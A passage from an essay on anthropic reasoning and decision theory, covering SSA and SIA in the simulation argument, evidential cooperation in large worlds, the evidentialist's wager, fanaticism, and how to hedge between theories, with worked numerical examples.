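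SSA and SIA both agree with the indifference premise once the proportion is known. They disagree about which of the three claims is likely to be true. Suppose you give a prior of 1/3 to each of three hypotheses: humanity dies out early, it matures but runs no simulations, or it matures and runs 999 simulated histories like ours. Suppose also that a mature humanity includes 9,000 times as many people as one history like ours. After taking your own existence and situation into account, your credences are:

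| | Dies out | No simulations | 999 simulations | You are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, people with experiences like ours | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| SSA, all observers | 91% | 0.01% | 9% | 9% |
| SIA | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

With the narrow reference class, your existence doesn't favour any of the hypotheses, so you have to choose between them on ordinary evidence. Bostrom presents the argument this way. With the wide class, the simulation argument turns into a Doomsday argument, because a person at our early stage would be unusual in a universe full of mature observers. SIA makes you almost certain that you live in a simulation, for the same reason that the presumptuous philosopher is almost certain of the larger universe. SIA also favours whichever hypothesis includes the most simulations of people in exactly your situation, so the figure could rise above 999.

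### Cooperating with distant agents

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld argued from similar assumptions that you should act partly on the values of agents you will never meet. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents who make decisions much as you do but have different values. If you help them by their own standards, that is evidence that they will help you by yours. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

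Suppose *N* distant agents share your values and *N* share a different set. Each agent, including you, can spend its resources purely on its own values, producing 1 unit of what it wants, or on a compromise that produces 0.8 units by each set of values. If everyone compromises, each set of values gets about 1.6*N* units instead of *N*.

A causal decision theorist won't compromise, because it costs her 0.2 units and has no effect on anyone far away. An evidential decision theorist also considers what her choice indicates about the others. Suppose that compromising raises the probability that each agent who shares her values compromises by *s*, and raises it by *d* for each agent who doesn't. Her expected gain is then

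0.8*dN* − 0.2*sN* − 0.2.

If *s* and *d* are both 1 percentage point, she gains as long as there are at least 34 agents of each kind. With a thousand of each, she gains 5.8 units. If *N* is small, she loses more from her own compromise than she gains from the rest, so the argument needs a large universe.

Even in a large universe, she expects to lose if *d* is less than a quarter of *s*, and her expected loss grows with the number of agents. Her choice therefore has to be reasonably strong evidence about agents whose values differ from hers, and these are the agents she has least reason to think she resembles.

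*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) analyses such compromises as a game between evidential decision theorists. The paper suggests that its results also apply to other theories that take account of dependencies between similar agents. It leaves aside what these dependencies are and how to tell whether two agents' decisions are dependent. Wei Dai's problem about people who can't read their own code makes those questions hard to answer. An exact copy of you in an identical room will do what you do, but a distant agent with other values has a different brain and history. The model also assumes a finite number of agents, which the paper calls problematic because there is probably a continuum of agents with a continuum of values.

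Evidential decision theorists also have to answer Conitzer's Dutch book. He suggests that they might restrict EDT to cases where a decision is evidence about something other than similar decisions, though he isn't sure this can be done coherently. They would then lose the argument for cooperating with distant agents, because it relies entirely on evidence about similar decisions.

Learning your own position can also weaken the argument. Suppose there are equal numbers of rich and poor agents, and the two groups have different values. A rich agent who helps gives up 2 units of what the rich want and provides 5 units of what the poor want. A poor agent who helps gives up 0.1 units of what the poor want and provides 1 unit of what the rich want. If everyone helps, the rich lose 1 unit of what they want per rich agent, and the poor gain 4.9 per poor agent. Someone who knows she is rich will therefore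 refuse to help, even if everyone's choices are perfectly correlated. If she had decided before she knew her group, and had wanted whichever values she ended up with to do well, she would have expected an average gain of 1.95 and agreed to help. An updateless agent might still keep to that agreement, but only if its prior comes from before it knew its position and its goals weren't already fixed on the values of the rich.

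Self-knowledge can have a similar effect. If you notice that you are inclined to compromise, you can already infer that agents like you probably are too. Compromising may then add little evidence about what they will do, so *s* and *d* shrink.

### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is fairly sure of CDT still can't ignore her distant counterparts if she gives EDT even a modest credence. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The closed box holds ten doses if the predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, forecast that she would take only that box.

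Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life. If she gives EDT a credence of 10 per cent and CDT 90 per cent, and weights each theory's stakes by her credence in it, EDT contributes 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 in favour of one box and CDT contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in favour of both. She therefore takes both boxes, by a margin of 0.02.

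Suppose that a thousand people elsewhere face the same choice, and that her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by 1 percentage point. Each adds 0.01 × 8.8 lives to what is at stake under EDT, bringing the total to 96.8. The weighted figure in favour of one box is now 9.68. The figure for both boxes is still 0.9, because she has no causal effect on the others. At 10 per cent credence, three such people would be enough to change her decision. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that at 1 per cent credence it would take about 1,025, far fewer than the 10¹⁶ people that Bostrom thinks could live on Earth in the future. The same argument works for someone who is torn between CDT and FDT.

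The wager assumes that people should hedge between decision theories, and MacAskill and colleagues give several reasons to do so. In one example, the open box is empty, so taking it makes no difference under CDT but costs $980,000 in expectation under EDT. Someone with 90 per cent credence in CDT loses nothing by leaving it. In another, the open box contains only a stick of gum, and the closed one may contain a million doses of the cure. Most people would give up the gum. But if the stakes are reversed, so that taking both boxes gains a million doses under CDT and loses only a stick of gum under EDT, taking both seems right. Finally, if a $5 book proved which theory was correct, it would seem reckless not to buy it before making a choice that could save ten lives. Yet whichever theory is correct, buying the book is worse by that theory's standard than just doing what the theory recommends.

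Someone could reply that she should just follow the theory she finds most plausible, a view known as My Favourite Theory. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they can't rule it out. If people should hedge between theories of choice, they should presumably also hedge between theories of how to hedge, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues assume that this regress has some solution, so they show at most that if people should hedge, they should usually act as EDT recommends.

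### Comparing the stakes

The wager also needs a common scale, on which saving a life is worth as much under EDT as under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it is, because the theories differ only in which probabilities they use. An altruist who is unsure which theory is correct has one view about how good it is to save a life, and that view applies under both.

An opponent can object that this choice of scale favours EDT from the start. Ethics has a similar problem comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism. If you give the two theories equal stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism has *n* times the stakes in a world of *n* people and nearly always wins. Some philosophers take this as a reason not to compare the theories that way.

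MacAskill and colleagues answer that their scale can also favour CDT. Suppose you can take $10,000 for charity, or leave it and probably find $20,000 in the other box. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the amounts, always chooses as you do, and gives his winnings to an organisation that cancels out the charity's work. The stakes of your choice are then $10,000 under CDT but only $4,800 under EDT. Without the twin, they would be $9,600 under EDT. This example shows that the scale doesn't always favour EDT. But MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare in a universe with vast numbers of people, so in practice EDT will nearly always have the larger stakes, and the objection still largely holds.

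The evil twin also raises the question of whom your decisions correlate with. Agents who reason like you might have values opposed to yours, and others might tend to do the reverse of what you do. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be a striking coincidence if all these correlations cancelled out exactly. If the harmful ones dominate, EDT recommends taking both boxes, and more is still at stake under EDT than under CDT. But if you had no idea which kind dominates, the possible gains and losses would cancel in your expected value calculation, however unlikely it is that the correlations themselves cancel. A defender of the wager can reply that you know of one agent with both your way of reasoning and your values, namely yourself. That is a weak reason to expect more allies than enemies.

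### When the most extreme theory decides

If the universe is infinite, the wager works even with less than 1 per cent credence in EDT. MacAskill and colleagues consider a rule that compares acts by their expected value in larger and larger regions around the agent. As the region grows, it includes more correlated people, so the stakes under EDT grow without limit while those under CDT stay the same. Once the region is large enough, EDT outweighs CDT, even if your credence in EDT is one in a trillion. They acknowledge that this rule conflicts with the very plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

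A method is called fanatical if it lets a theory you almost entirely reject determine all your decisions. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines this problem for people who weight moral theories by credence and stakes. One remedy is to cap how much can be at stake. Baker argues that this fails in ethics because some of the moral theories a person takes seriously have no cap, and the person can't impose one on them.

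A cap fits the wager better, because EDT and CDT use the same values here. If the agent's own values have an upper limit, so do the stakes under EDT. But she would then have to care less about saving a life when many others have already been saved, which Baker finds implausible and many altruists would reject.

Another remedy is to rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of values. Baker objects that this makes the method insensitive to stakes. If we rescaled EDT and CDT separately for each choice between two boxes, we would always follow the theory in which we had more credence. This would remove the wager, but it would also remove the reason to give up a stick of gum for a good chance of a million cures.

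Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that people should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. For example, someone who rejects it must let her ranking of risky options depend on remote events that her choice doesn't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. The argument concerns small probabilities of very good outcomes, so it supports the wager only if we should treat a small credence in a theory of choice like a small probability of an outcome, which a follower of My Favourite Theory denies.

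### Mixing SIA with SSA

Someone who is unsure which anthropic rule is right might average the credences the rules imply. Suppose she is equally confident in SSA and SIA and wakes in one of the numbered rooms, where there is one person if the coin landed heads and ten if it landed tails. Her credence in tails should be 1/2 under SSA and 10/11 under SIA, so the average is about 70 per cent. If she then finds a 1 on her door and still trusts the two rules equally, she averages 1/11 and 1/2 and gets about 30 per cent.

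Bayes' rule gives a different answer. The probability of finding a 1 was 55 per cent under SSA and 18 per cent under SIA. If she updates on finding a 1, her credence in SIA falls to 25 per cent and her credence in tails to 19 per cent. She therefore has to either break Bayes' rule or treat the number on a door as evidence about whether SSA or SIA is correct. The second option is odd because neither is a claim about the rooms.

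Averaging at least seems to prevent SIA from dominating a person's credences. In the presumptuous philosopher's case, someone with only 1 per cent credence in SIA would have about 50.5 per cent credence in the larger universe. But SIA can still dominate her decisions if she also uses EDT. Suppose she gives a prior of 10⁻¹⁵ to a theory on which 10¹² times as many people are in her situation and all choose as she does. Her choice then has 10¹² times as much at stake if that theory is true.

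Under SSA, the large universe counts for a thousandth as much in her decision as the small one, since 10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹² is 1/1,000. Under SIA, her credence in the large universe is about 1/1,000. If she gives SIA 1 per cent of her credence, her mixed credence in the large universe is about 10⁻⁵. Multiplied by the stakes of 10¹², this makes the large universe count for ten million times as much as the small one. Even a 1 per cent credence in SIA therefore leads her to act for the large universe instead of the small one.

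This is the evidential thirder's double counting on a larger scale. If she used CDT, the mixed credence would be harmless, because her own act has the same effect in either universe.

### Checking whether the theories agree

A person can check whether the theories recommend the same action, instead of combining them into a single figure. Suppose she gives equal priors to a world with no simulations and one with 999 simulated histories for each real one. She can make a donation that lowers her own welfare by 1 unit. It gives other people *b* units if she is in the real history, and nothing if she is in a simulation. She cares equally about everyone, and all her counterparts choose as she does.

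| Rules | She should donate if *b* is more than |
|---|---|
| SSA with CDT | 2 |
| SSA with EDT | 500.5 |
| SIA with CDT | 500.5 |
| SIA with EDT | 999 |

The SSA figures use the narrow reference class of people with experiences like hers. An updateless agent that adds up everyone's welfare also has a limit of 500.5. If the donation would bring others 10,000 units, she should donate under all these theories, so she doesn't need to know which is correct or whether she lives in a simulation. If it would bring only 1 unit, she shouldn't donate under any of them. Between 2 and 999 units, whether she should donate depends on the theory.

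The agreement also depends on the number of simulations. With a million simulated histories instead of 999, the highest limit rises to about a million, so a benefit of 10,000 is no longer large enough for all the theories to agree. She therefore has to check the factual assumptions as well as the theories.

If some theories are indifferent, as in the case of the empty box, she can follow the others without comparing stakes. But in the choice between one dose of the cure and ten, CDT and EDT conflict. She has to compare their stakes, follow her favourite theory, or look for more evidence about which is right.

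She also has to decide which theories are serious enough to include, and the method has no rule for this. A mistake is less dangerous here than in the wager, though. Adding an eccentric theory to her list can leave her without a option that all the theories support, but that theory can't determine her decision just because it implies higher stakes.
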